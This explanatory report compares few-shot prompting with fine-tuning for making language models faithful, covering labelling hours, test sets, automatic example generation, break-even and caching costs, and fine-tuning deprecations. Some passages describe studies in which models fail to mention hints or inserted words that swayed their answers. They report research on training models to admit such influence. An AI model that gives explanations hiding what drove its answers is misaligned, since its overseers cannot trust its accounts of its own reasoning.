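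The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss for the correct token $y_t$. The sum runs over every token $v$ that could come next, and $\lambda$, which they set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty. If the copy and the new model give the same probabilities, the penalty is zero. If the copy gives one token a probability of 0.9 and the new model gives it 0.5, and we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, the penalty is about 0.37.

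They also tried training only the attention components, for cases where the model needs to learn a task but no new facts.

| Training on known and new facts | Accuracy on other known facts | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78% | 95% |
| Self-distillation | 91% | within 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning |
| Attention components only | 93% | 1% |

LoRA alone was not enough, as it and three other ways of limiting changes to the weights left accuracy on known facts between 78% and 84%. On the realistic instruction data, self-distillation and attention-only training both left the model more accurate on the tested facts than it was before training. Self-distillation scored slightly higher than ordinary fine-tuning on response quality, and attention-only training slightly lower.

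The usual way to reduce the conflict between faithfulness and instruction following is to mix training data for both. Wu and colleagues found that this helped but left room for improvement. They sampled several responses from the mixed-data model, had automatic judges score each one for both qualities, and trained the model further on the best responses. With 8,000 of these examples, faithfulness rose by up to 18.8% over mixing alone, and the model followed instructions as well as before. The same kinds of judge chose the training examples and scored the results, so the results may overstate the gains.

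A developer has much less control over damage from the maker's own training. Zahraei and colleagues repeated the DPO stage with preference pairs that rewarded faithful summaries of conflicting documents, and the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Repeating that stage requires the preference data and the model's weights from before DPO. A developer who can use a model only through a company's service can change the prompt, but has to test each change on that model, as Gemma's results show.

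Adding demonstrations after fine-tuning may not repair a model either. In the translation tests by Malu and colleagues, models fine-tuned without demonstrations used a closely related example less well than models that had not been fine-tuned. The researchers got better results by varying the demonstrations during training. Half of the training prompts had random demonstrations, a quarter had the most similar ones, and a quarter combined one related example with random others. They also added some paraphrases of the source sentence. The resulting models used related examples well and still worked without them. They also translated both sentences that the other models had answered by copying, although the Tamil translation referred to Iraqi journalists instead of the Iraq Study Group.

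## How many examples does each method need, and what does it take to make them?

At the rate Hegselmann and colleagues reported, checking five demonstrations for fabrications takes about 3.5 person-hours, and checking 100 training examples takes about 70. The gap narrows considerably if the developer counts the test set, and it disappears if a program picks different demonstrations for every request. Programs can also make examples with little human work, but mistakes in the scoring method then end up in the examples.

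### The numbers researchers used

| Study | Task | Demonstrations | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegselmann and colleagues | Patient summaries | 5 | 100 |
| Minder and colleagues | Following or ignoring a passage | 10 | 2,048 |
| Aali and colleagues | Hospital course summaries | 1 | 2,000 |
| Alqarni and colleagues | Copying answers from financial reports | 5 or 10 | 3,200 |
| *InterviewSim* | Answering as a public figure | 100 | about 1,375 per person |
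| Hase and Potts | Admitting the influence of hints | – | 1,000 |
| Doi and colleagues | Explaining a prediction with one word | – | 50,000 |
| Huang and colleagues | Avoiding unfaithful words in summaries | – | about 112,000, from four models |

These numbers are poor evidence of how many examples each method needs. In their main results, Minder and colleagues report only one number of examples for each method, so 200 training examples might have worked as well as 2,048. Hegselmann and colleagues used 100 partly because people had to check each one by hand. They considered 100 too few for LED, the older model, and gave it more than 20,000, so the number needed also depends on the model.

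Prompt length often limited the number of demonstrations in few-shot prompting. Van Veen and colleagues kept doubling the number until more than 1% of the prompts were too long for the model. The progress notes in their study averaged 1,013 tokens, and the summaries averaged 23. At those lengths, Llama 2's 4,096-token limit leaves room for the new note and two demonstrations, but not four. GPT-4's 32,768-token limit leaves room for 16.

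### How faithfulness changes with more examples

A learning curve, which plots a score against the number of examples, is better evidence than a single result of how many examples a method needs. *InterviewSim* includes a short learning curve for prompting, in which contradictions fell as the number of past answers rose from 100 to 500 and then levelled off.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured how many examples fine-tuning needs. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe its own features, which are directions in a model's internal numbers that become active on related inputs. For a feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names". They also trained Qwen3-8B to describe Llama's features, and tried copying the description of the most similar feature in the training data.

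The table shows how much of its own final score each method reached with 1,024 training features per layer, or 0.8% of the data.

| Method | Judge's rating of the description | How well the description predicts when the feature is active |
|---|---|---|
| Llama describes itself | 71% | 80% |
| Qwen describes Llama | 35% | 24% |
| Copy the nearest description | 55% | 56% |

Llama's final rating was 76 out of 100, so 71% of it is about 54. The untrained model scored 40, even with the best of five attempts. Most of the improvement was therefore still to come, even though 1,024 features in each layer already add up to about 32,000 examples. Describing a feature is also a different task from explaining an answer, so we can infer little from the curve about how many examples of honest reasoning a model needs.

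In summarisation, a score that rises with more training examples can be misleading. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Learning for Generation* (2022) reports that the ROUGE-2 score of a model with 357 million weights, fine-tuned on XSum, rose from 8.1 with 1,000 examples to 10.8 with 5,000 and 12.5 with 10,000. But ROUGE-2 measures overlap with reference summaries that often contain unsupported details, so faithfulness could have fallen as the score rose.

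*FactPEGASUS* (2022) gives a reason to suspect that it did. It tested two summarisation models after every tenth of their training, using three automatic measures of factuality. Both models became less factual as fine-tuning went on, although the one designed to resist this declined only about half as much. The tests tracked the length of training, not the number of examples, but a developer who adds data often trains for longer too.

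Theory suggests that a model may need few fine-tuning examples if it already has the knowledge. Huang and colleagues, who studied one-layer models, proved that the number of examples their model needs grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of stored facts. If that power were two, a model with a million facts would need four times as many examples as one with a thousand. The proof covers a simplified model that stores its facts in a fixed layer, so we can't use it to calculate how many examples a real model needs.

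### A labelling bill

Hegselmann and colleagues' two annotators each spent 70 hours on 200 summaries:

$$\frac{2 \times 70}{200} = 0.7 \text{ person-hours per summary}$$

At that rate, five demonstrations take 3.5 person-hours and 100 training examples take 70. These figures cover finding the fabrications but not rewriting the summaries to remove them. They may be too low for other hospital records, because the researchers chose cases with a hospital course of at most 4,000 characters to reduce the work.

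Using one annotator would cost less. Each student needed about 18 minutes for a doctor's summary, so a single reader could check five summaries in 1.5 hours and 100 in 30 hours. But the students had independently agreed on only 54% of the fabrications in the doctors' summaries. If only one student spotted each of the remaining 46%, a single reader would miss 23% of all the fabrications on average, leaving about 66 of the 286 in the supposedly clean training set.

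### The test set

Both methods need test examples, which comparisons of labor often omit. Marking the 100 test summaries took the two students 24 hours each, including time to settle disagreements, or 48 person-hours in total. Adding this to the time spent making the other examples gives 51.5 person-hours for few-shot prompting with five demonstrations and 118 for fine-tuning on 100 training examples. Including the test set reduces the ratio between the two methods from 20 to 2.3.

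Those 100 summaries covered only 20 patients, too few to show clearly whether cleaning the examples had helped. For a difference $d$ between two average counts to equal two standard errors, the number of records has to be:

$$n = \frac{4(s_1^2 + s_2^2)}{d^2}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are again the standard deviations. Testing GPT-4's difference of 0.30 between original and cleaned demonstrations would require 58 records. Marking two summaries of each record would take about 56 person-hours, sixteen times as long as checking the five demonstrations. Even then, the test would miss a true difference of this size about half the time. Each summary might also take longer to mark than in the study, where the students could read a record once and mark five summaries of it.

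Fine-tuning may need another set of examples for choosing the training settings. Van Veen and colleagues set aside 250 test examples for most of their datasets, and another 250 for validation where they fine-tuned. Hase and Potts used 2,000 test questions for most of their datasets, twice as many as for training, and Doi and colleagues used 5,000. These sets took little human time because the researchers could score them by running models.

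### When every request gets different demonstrations

Checking five demonstrations takes little work only if the developer uses the same five for every request. Van Veen and colleagues instead searched their training data for the examples most similar to each new input. For one set of chest X-ray reports, they had about 2,900 examples left after setting aside the test and validation data, and they used these for both prompting and fine-tuning. Alqarni and colleagues also took their similar demonstrations from the fine-tuning data.

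Retrieval therefore removes few-shot prompting's advantage of needing fewer labels. Checking a pool of 100 patient summaries takes the same 70 person-hours whether the developer searches it for prompt examples or trains on it. Leaving the pool unchecked is risky, because the doctors' summaries averaged 2.86 fabrications each, so five of them would add about 14 fabrications to the prompt.

A developer could check only the examples that the search selects. This would save work if there are few requests, or if the requests are so similar that the search keeps selecting the same examples.

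### Making examples without people

The studies used four main ways to produce examples automatically. The first row of the table comes from the summarisation study by Huang and colleagues, the second from Ley and colleagues, the third from Hase and Potts and the fourth from Doi and colleagues.

| Method | Usable examples | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep summaries that another model judges faithful | 17% of chat summaries from a model with 1 billion weights, 70% from one with 8 billion | One summary and one judgement per attempt |
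| Keep the chain of thought with the best early-answering score | One per question, however low the score | Ten chains per question, and an answer after each step of each chain |
| Rewrite reasoning that fails a simulator's test | About 98% of questions with planted hints, about 92.5% of more general ones | Two or more runs per question, the simulator's predictions, and up to ten rewrites of each failure |
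| Delete words to find the most influential one | One per text, but only 30% to 44% pass the faithfulness test on tweets | One run per word, plus one for the full text |

Selection works worst for the least faithful models. To collect 1,000 faithful chat summaries, the larger Llama model would have to write about 1,430 and the smaller one about 5,900. The summaries that pass may also be the easy ones, in which case the model would train on few of the conversations it tends to misreport.

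Choosing examples by early-answering score takes more computing. If each chain has five steps, ten chains require 60 answers per question, because the model answers once before the first step and once after each step. Ley and colleagues scored the whole training set even when they wanted only a few demonstrations. Few-shot prompting then takes as much computing to prepare as fine-tuning, and in their tests the highest-scoring examples did barely better than random ones.

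Rewriting wastes fewer questions because it can use the failures. If a share $f$ of the reasoning is already faithful and rewriting fixes a share $r$ of the rest:

$$\text{yield} = f + (1 - f)\,r$$

With planted hints, keeping the best sample typically gave 0.80, and rewriting fixed 90% of the remaining cases, for a total of 0.98. For general questions, keeping the best of eight samples gave 0.85, and rewriting fixed half of the remaining cases, for a total of 0.925. Hase and Potts repeated the process before each round of training because the model's behaviour had changed since the previous round.

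Deleting words takes many more runs, though each run only has to produce a prediction. A 15-word tweet takes 16 runs, so 50,000 such tweets would take 800,000. If the developer kept only the explanations that passed the faithfulness test, 15,000 to 22,000 would remain.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) describe another difficulty: the examples fit only one model. One question says that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and asks why. A model might answer that Jordan wanted to help, but switch to "to take credit" if the researchers insert the word "secretly". A faithful explanation should then mention that word. Another model might give the same answer with or without the word, so the researchers had to build a new dataset for each model.

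They also wanted the insertion to change the answer in half of the examples, since otherwise a model could score well by never mentioning the insertion. If insertions change a share $q$ of answers, a balanced set of $N$ examples takes about $N/(2q)$ attempts. Cheah and colleagues used sets of 6,000 examples. A set that size would take about 8,600 attempts with hints that change 35% of answers, as Hase and Potts's did, and 60,000 if a random word changed only 5%.

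Cheah and colleagues computed these labels once, before training. As the model changes, a word that used to affect its answer may stop doing so, but training still rewards the model for mentioning it. The researchers acknowledge that part of their improvement may come from the model's decisions moving towards the old labels.

More examples also won't help if they train the wrong task. Cheah and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed the answer. The models became much better at detecting the insertion's influence, but still failed to mention it when asked to explain their answers. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate mentions did change the explanations.

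### When the scoring method is wrong

Automatic scoring can introduce many unnoticed errors into the training data. Hegselmann and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a detector on the 100 doctor-written summaries. Its best version found 20.8% of the fabrications, and 20% of the passages it flagged were fabrications. At those rates, it would have caught about 59 of the 286 fabrications and wrongly flagged about 238 other passages. A developer who deleted everything it flagged would remove about four supported passages for every fabrication. GPT-4 is old now, and current models may do much better, but a developer would have to test them on summaries in which people have marked the fabrications.

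A scoring method can also make the same kind of error consistently. Cheah and colleagues checked whether an explanation mentioned an inserted word by searching for forms of that word. An explanation that Jordan "hid what he was doing" would therefore count as omitting "secretly", even though it is faithful to the word's meaning. Their method would then train the model to repeat the exact word. The detector that Seethakantha and colleagues used had a similar weakness with contradictions.

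Imperfect examples don't always limit what a model can learn. On tweets, Doi and colleagues' trained models usually scored 4 to 10 points below the explanations built for their training, but in one of the six cases the model scored 16 points above them. Li and colleagues found that Llama's descriptions predicted when new features were active slightly better than the reference descriptions did (45.1 against 43.3), which they attribute to noise in the references. Training can average out random errors in the examples, but not a blind spot that biases them all in the same direction.

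People therefore still need to read a sample of the examples before anyone trains a model on them. If 50 randomly chosen examples contain no errors, a developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the whole set are faulty. For patient summaries, that check would take 35 person-hours, half the time needed to check a training set of 100 by hand.

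## What does each method cost to run, and when does fine-tuning pay for itself?

A developer who puts ten demonstrations in a prompt pays for them with every request, while fine-tuning requires a single payment for training. The break-even point is the number of requests after which fine-tuning has cost less in total. If both methods use the same model, training on 2,048 examples breaks even on computing after about 1,840 requests. The break-even point rises to about 18,400 requests if the provider stores the processed demonstrations and charges a tenth of the usual price for them. Paying people to check the training examples can raise it to hundreds of thousands. If the fine-tuned model costs more to run, fine-tuning may never pay for itself.

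### How much cheaper was fine-tuning in 2022?

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, fine-tuned T0, an 11-billion-weight model, on a few dozen examples per task. They trained only a small set of added numbers that scale some of the model's internal values. They compared the fine-tuned model with other models on nine datasets that involve choosing from a list of answers, and estimated the computing in operations (single additions or multiplications).

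| Model | Method | Operations per request | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0, 11 billion weights | Fine-tuned | 1.1 trillion | 72.4% |
| T0, 11 billion | Zero-shot | 1.1 trillion | 66.9% |
| T5+LM, 11 billion | Few-shot | 45 trillion | 49.6% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | Few-shot | 1,400 trillion | 66.6% |

The estimates use a rule of thumb that running a model with $N$ weights takes about $2N$ operations per token. T0 takes only $N$, because half of its weights read the input and the other half write the output. A typical request had 103 tokens, and the few-shot prompts added 41 demonstrations of 98 tokens each. The ratio between GPT-3 and the fine-tuned T0 is therefore:

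$$\frac{2 \times 175 \times 10^9 \times (41 \times 98 + 103)}{11 \times 10^9 \times 103} \approx 1{,}270$$

With demonstrations, T5+LM took 40 times as many operations as the fine-tuned T0. T0 was built from T5+LM and has the same size and design, so the demonstrations account for that factor of 40. The remaining factor of about 32 comes from the models, since GPT-3 has 16 times as many weights as T0 and uses each of them for every token.

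The difference in accuracy also comes partly from the models. T0 had already been trained on a wide mixture of tasks, and without any examples in its prompt, it matched GPT-3. Fine-tuning then added 5.5 points. Liu and colleagues left T0 out of the few-shot comparison because it did worse with examples than without them.

Training took about 27,000 trillion operations, roughly as many as 19 few-shot requests to GPT-3. Compared with few-shot requests to T5+LM, training breaks even after about 615 requests. These figures exclude an earlier stage, in which the researchers trained the added parameters on T0's original mixture of tasks. That stage used 200 times as many sequences, but a developer could reuse the result for every later task. On a smaller version of T0, the earlier stage raised accuracy from 64.6% to 65.8%.

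### The break-even point for one model

By the same rule of thumb, training takes about $6N$ operations per token. Let $T$ be the number of training tokens, counted again for each pass through the data, and let the prompt contain $k$ demonstrations of $D$ tokens each. Training then takes $6NT$ operations in total, and the demonstrations add $2NkD$ to every request. The break-even point is:

$$n = \frac{6NT}{2NkD} = \frac{3T}{kD}$$

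The size of the model cancels out. So do the new document and the answer, because both methods have to process them.

Minder and colleagues compared ten demonstrations with 2,048 training examples. If every example has 300 tokens and training makes three passes, then:

$$n = \frac{3 \times (2{,}048 \times 300 \times 3)}{10 \times 300} \approx 1{,}840$$

When the training examples and demonstrations have the same average length, the length cancels out too. The break-even number of requests is then three times the number of passes, multiplied by the number of training examples and divided by the number of demonstrations. With three passes, that would be 180 requests for the 100 training examples and five demonstrations that Hegselmann and colleagues used, and 2,880 for the 3,200 examples and ten demonstrations in the study of financial reports by Alqarni and colleagues.

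These figures are for a single training run. A developer who tries five combinations of settings pays for five runs, so the break-even point is five times as high. LoRA lowers the break-even point by up to a third because it skips most of the work of calculating changes to the frozen weights.

### Prompt caching

As a model reads a prompt, each layer calculates two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value, which it uses to process later tokens. In most current language models, these depend only on the token and the text before it. If every prompt starts with the same demonstrations, the provider can therefore store their keys and values and reuse them, which is called prompt caching. For this to work, the new document has to come after the demonstrations, and changing the first demonstration means processing all of them again.

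If caching reduces the cost of the demonstrations to a share $c$ of the full cost, the break-even point becomes:

$$n = \frac{3T}{c\,kD}$$

With $c = 0.1$, the figure of 1,840 rises to about 18,400.

Caching would bring the version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights down to about 1.3 trillion operations, compared with 1.1 trillion for the fine-tuned T0. The largest version would still take about 32 times as many operations as T0. Liu and colleagues' argument that caching would not bring any version of GPT-3 close to their fine-tuned model in computation therefore holds for the largest version but not for the smaller one. The smaller version's accuracy was only 57.2%, so the reason to fine-tune would have been higher accuracy rather than less computation.

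Providers now offer a large discount on cached text but may charge to store it. The table shows prices in dollars per million tokens from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list that predates the November 2026 release of GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Storing for 30 minutes | Storing for 12 hours | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 1.00 | 12.50 | 25.00 | 50.00 |
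| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Cached tokens cost 5% or 10% of the normal price. If the storage fee replaces the normal charge for the first request, 30-minute caching starts saving money with the second request within the caching period, and 12-hour caching with the third.

The discount is therefore smaller for a developer with little traffic. Someone who sends one request an hour gets no benefit from 30-minute storage. With 12-hour storage on GPT-6 Luna, the demonstrations cost 2.5 times the normal price in the first request and a tenth of it in each of the next eleven. That averages 30% of the full price, which puts the break-even point at about 6,100.

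Caching also saves little when a developer retrieves different demonstrations for each request, because the prompts might share an opening instruction but not the demonstrations that follow it.

Discounts on cached text seem to be growing. According to the price tracker *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), OpenAI's newest flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs $8 per million input tokens, or $0.40 if they are cached. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, demonstrations cost 60% less if they are cached and 20% less if they are not.

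### The same calculation in money

Prices don't follow the rule of thumb exactly, and a developer has other bills to pay. Let $F$ be the extra fixed cost of fine-tuning, including training and any labelling and testing that few-shot prompting would not need. Let $p$ and $q$ be the prices of one input token and one output token for the original model. If the new request has $Q$ tokens, the answer has $A$, and the fine-tuned model costs $s$ times as much to run, then:

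$$n = \frac{F}{c\,p\,kD - (s - 1)(pQ + qA)}$$

The saving per request from fine-tuning is the price of the demonstrations minus the surcharge for running a fine-tuned model. If this saving is zero or negative, fine-tuning never pays for itself. This calculation assumes that both methods produce answers of the same length.

Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* gives prices for Tinker, a service that fine-tunes openly available models with LoRA. It lists no surcharge for running the fine-tuned versions, so $s = 1$. The table applies these late-2026 prices to the earlier example and counts only the training bill. The example has 2,048 training examples, three passes and ten demonstrations of 300 tokens.

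| Model | Training bill in dollars | Break-even without caching | Break-even with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.81 | 1,390 | 6,930 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.36 | 1,370 | 6,860 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 2.76 | 3,070 | 30,700 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.56 | 3,610 | 18,100 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 58.98 | 3,280 | 16,400 |

The results are close to the theoretical ones because Thinking Machines charges 2.2 to 5.9 times as much for a training token as for an input token, and the rule-of-thumb ratio is 3. The training run costs less than $60 even for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion weights.

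### When fine-tuning never pays

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 mini*, the model costs $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.60 per million output tokens before fine-tuning. OpenAI charges twice as much to run the fine-tuned version, plus $5 per million tokens for training. At double the price, fine-tuning saves money only if the demonstrations cost more than the rest of the request.

Suppose each request has 250 input tokens and a 50-token answer, and few-shot prompting adds 3,000 tokens of demonstrations:

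| Model and method | Cost of 1,000 requests in dollars |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, demonstrations without caching | 1.38 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, demonstrations with caching | 0.48 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned | 0.36 |
| GPT-6 Luna, demonstrations without caching | 0.35 |
| GPT-6 Luna, demonstrations with caching | 0.08 |

Training on the 2,048 examples costs $9.22, so fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini breaks even after about 9,000 requests without caching and 77,000 with it. With longer documents, it may never break even. The surcharge for using the fine-tuned model exceeds the whole cost of the demonstrations once the new input is longer than 550 tokens with caching, or 2,800 without it. Many documents that a developer would want summarised faithfully are longer than that.

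GPT-6 Luna is cheaper still. Even without caching, prompting it costs slightly less than running the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini. These figures exclude Luna's storage fees and any reasoning it writes before the answer, which could cost more than the answer. The comparison is also fair only if Luna is at least as faithful, which a developer would have to test.

New models keep changing this calculation. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had priced the two models at most half as high as their predecessors. If the prices of training and running a model both fall by half, it takes the same number of requests to recover the cost of training. But the cost of labelling doesn't fall, so it takes twice as many requests to recover.

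Fine-tuning also has nothing to save if an instruction works just as well without examples, as it did when GPT-4 wrote patient summaries.

However, fine-tuning can pay for itself quickly if it lets a small model replace a large one, as T0 replaced GPT-3. At the same request length, GPT-6.1 Sol with cached demonstrations costs $1.30 per 1,000 requests, and a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B costs $0.08. The savings would cover the $0.81 training bill after about 660 requests. Whether the small model is faithful enough matters far more than the exact break-even point.

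### Labelling, testing and retraining

Labelling can cost thousands of times more than training. For the patient summaries, checking five demonstrations took 3.5 person-hours and checking 100 training examples took 70. At an assumed $50 an hour, the extra 66.5 hours cost $3,325. If each example has 1,000 tokens, training Qwen3.8-27B for three passes over all 100 costs $1.23.

| What the developer counts | Break-even without caching | Break-even with caching |
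|---|---|---|
| Training only | 350 | 1,760 |
| Training and extra labelling | 950,000 | 4.8 million |

A hospital that sends 100 patients home a day would take 26 years to reach 950,000 requests. But the five demonstrations would cost it only 35 cents a day, far less than avoiding a single medication error would be worth, so running cost is not a good reason to choose either method.

If the developer instead searches the 100 checked examples for the five most similar to each request, both methods have the same labelling cost, so fine-tuning would break even after about 350 requests.

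Fine-tuning usually requires more testing than few-shot prompting, so the break-even calculation should include the cost of the extra testing. Marking another 20 patient summaries by hand, at the rate in the earlier study, would take about 10 hours. At $50 an hour, that would cost about $500 and add almost 140,000 requests to the break-even point without caching.

The developer must also reach the break-even point before the provider retires the model. The developer can reuse checked summaries to train the replacement, so the second training run mainly adds computing and testing costs. Examples for reasoning faithfulness are harder to reuse because they fit only one model. Moving a few-shot prompt to a new model also requires testing, and sometimes new demonstrations, but no training.

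### Which models can developers still fine-tune?

OpenAI is ending the service that lets customers fine-tune its models themselves. Its price list includes fine-tuning only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and none for the GPT-6 family. According to OpenAI, the last dates are:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days lost access to training |
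| 6 January 2027 | Remaining customers can no longer train new models |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their fine-tuned versions |

A model that a customer trains just before the January deadline will therefore work for little more than a week. The shutdown also affects GPT-4.1 mini models like the one Alqarni and colleagues fine-tuned to copy answers from financial reports. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, so a developer who stays with OpenAI will have to recreate the tuned behaviour with a prompt.

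Other customers had to move earlier, because OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion thread on the company's forum, one user asked whether the money spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted. For many customers, that depends on whether they broke even before their model shut down.

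Openly available models are still easy to fine-tune. Thinking Machines offers training for recent models such as Qwen3.8-27B, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its service for running models in production is still in testing and covers only its three Inkling models, so developers may need to run other fine-tuned models elsewhere.

Hosted services retire open models too. In June 2026, Thinking Machines removed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in the study by Minder and colleagues, and several of the Qwen3 models from mid-2025. But anyone with a copy of an open model's weights can keep running and training it on other hardware. This removes the deadline, though they have to maintain or rent the hardware.

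### What small training runs have cost

Hase and Potts provide a small version of their reasoning faithfulness experiment that costs about $6.25 and takes about 2.5 hours to run. It trains gpt-oss-20b to report when a hint influenced its answer. The experiment uses 800 training questions, 800 test questions and two rounds of training. In a single trial, it raised their score from 0.47 to 0.82.

That price includes creating the examples, because models do the rewriting and checking. At Thinking Machines' late-2026 prices, adding ten 300-token demonstrations to each prompt would cost $0.54 per 1,000 requests to gpt-oss-20b, or $0.11 with caching. The training would break even after about 11,600 requests, or 58,000 with caching. Hase and Potts did not test such a prompt, so it might be much less effective than the training.

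Fine-tuning was already cheap in 2022. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 11-billion-weight T0 model on one dataset in about half an hour, using a single processor that cost about $2 to rent for that time.

Later that year, Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues cut the cost to 2.5 cents with a method called SetFit (*Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts*, 2022). It starts from a small model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers. Training on pairs of sentences moves their lists closer together if the sentences share a label and further apart if they don't. A simple classifier then learns to predict the label from the numbers. Pairing helps when examples are scarce, because eight sentences make 28 pairs.

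| Method, with 8 examples per label | Weights | Training time | Cost in dollars | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SetFit | 110 million | 30 seconds | 0.025 | 62.3 |
| Fine-tuning a smaller T0, as Liu and colleagues did | 3 billion | 700 seconds | 0.70 | 63.4 |

SetFit was 28 times cheaper for almost the same score. But it can only sort text into categories, so it can't write a summary or a chain of thought. Its figures are now useful mainly as evidence that computing stopped being the main cost of small fine-tuning projects years ago.

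### Speed, room in the prompt and storage

Demonstrations delay the start of an answer because the model has to process them first. The delay is usually shorter than the length of the demonstrations suggests, since a model can process many tokens at once but generates its answer one token at a time. Caching the demonstrations removes most of the delay, but some extra work remains because the model still uses them during generation. Both Liu and colleagues and Tunstall and colleagues compared operations rather than response times, and Liu and colleagues warn that delay and power use also depend on the hardware.

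The length of the answer can matter more than the demonstrations. On GPT-6 Luna, 60 tokens of output cost the same as 3,000 cached tokens, so an answer 60 tokens longer adds as much to the cost as 3,000 cached tokens of demonstrations. It also takes more time to generate. Differences of about that size occur in practice. In the study by Hegselmann and colleagues, GPT-4's summaries were at least 50 words longer than the fine-tuned Llama's.

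Fine-tuned models can also be slower to serve because their requests are harder to batch. Providers save time by processing many customers' requests together. This is simple when the customers all use the same model with different prompts, but Liu and colleagues note that it takes more computation or becomes awkward with methods such as LoRA, which change the weight matrices differently for each task. They designed their own method to avoid this problem. The problem may be one reason some providers charge more to run fine-tuned models.

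Fitting demonstrations into the prompt is much less of a problem than it was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a limit of 1,050,000 tokens, so ten demonstrations of 300 tokens each take up 0.3% of the space. But prompts longer than 272,000 tokens cost twice as much per input token, so adding those demonstrations to a 270,000-token document raises the input price from $2.70 to $5.46. Using fewer demonstrations would avoid the higher rate. Fine-tuning would too, but OpenAI doesn't offer it for this model.

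Fine-tuning takes more storage than a prompt, but rarely enough to matter. In the 2022 study, the numbers that fine-tuning added for one task took up 4.2 megabytes, while the text of the 41 demonstrations took up 16 kilobytes. The added numbers for 10,000 tasks would take up about as much space as T0 itself.

Cached demonstrations can take up a lot of space. Liu and colleagues calculated that the keys and values for 32 demonstrations of 512 tokens each would fill more than 144 gigabytes for GPT-3, because every token needs two lists of 12,288 numbers in each of 96 layers. Providers have to keep this data in fast storage, which helps explain why they charge for storing it and delete it after minutes or hours.

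### Training the stored demonstrations

A developer can also fine-tune the cached demonstrations and leave the model's weights alone. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, start with the keys and values that a model calculates for ordinary demonstrations. They then adjust these numbers so that the model gives better answers to the demonstration questions:

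$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{k} -\log p_\theta\left(y^{(i)} \mid \Theta^{-i}, x^{(i)}\right)$$

Here $\Theta$ is the full set of stored keys and values, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, which stay frozen. $\Theta^{-i}$ leaves out the part that came from demonstration $i$, so that the model can't simply look up the answer $y^{(i)}$ when it sees the question $x^{(i)}$ again. Some of the other stored tokens are also hidden at random during training, so that the model doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them.

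The table compares the method with few-shot prompting, LoRA and test-time training, which adjusts the weights with LoRA while keeping the other demonstrations in the prompt. Each method had at most 16 examples per task. The figures are accuracy, with training time per task in brackets.

| Test and model | Few-shot prompting | LoRA | Test-time training | Context Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 language tasks, GPT-2 | 35.6% | 42.8% (156 s) | 44.1% (342 s) | 44.2% (145 s) |
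| MMLU, Llama 3.2 3B | 41.2% | 40.1% (16 s) | 43.6% (30 s) | 43.7% (9 s) |
| BIG-Bench Hard, Llama 3 8B | 50.4% | 51.7% (9 s) | 57.8% (14 s) | 57.9% (7 s) |
| ARC puzzles, Llama 3.2 1B | 13.3% | 13.5% (14 s) | 23.8% (56 s) | 23.8% (26 s) |

Context Tuning performed as well as test-time training in half the time or less, and it beat few-shot prompting by 2.5 to 10.5 points. LoRA did no better than few-shot prompting on MMLU and only slightly better on BIG-Bench Hard and the ARC puzzles, which suggests that a handful of examples may be too few for ordinary fine-tuning. On BIG-Bench Hard, Context Tuning also helped newer and larger models, raising Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 63.1% to 69.1%. Without either of its precautions against memorising, Context Tuning's accuracy on MMLU fell to 40.2%, below that of prompting with the original demonstrations.

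The trained version takes up as much space as the ordinary cached demonstrations, and the model processes it in the same way. It is therefore no cheaper per request than a cached prompt, and only better outputs would justify the training. Lu and colleagues measured only whether answers were correct, so it isn't clear whether the method would reduce fabrications or make reasoning more faithful. The method also requires access to the model's stored keys and values, so developers can use it with an open model but not with one that a company offers only through text prompts.
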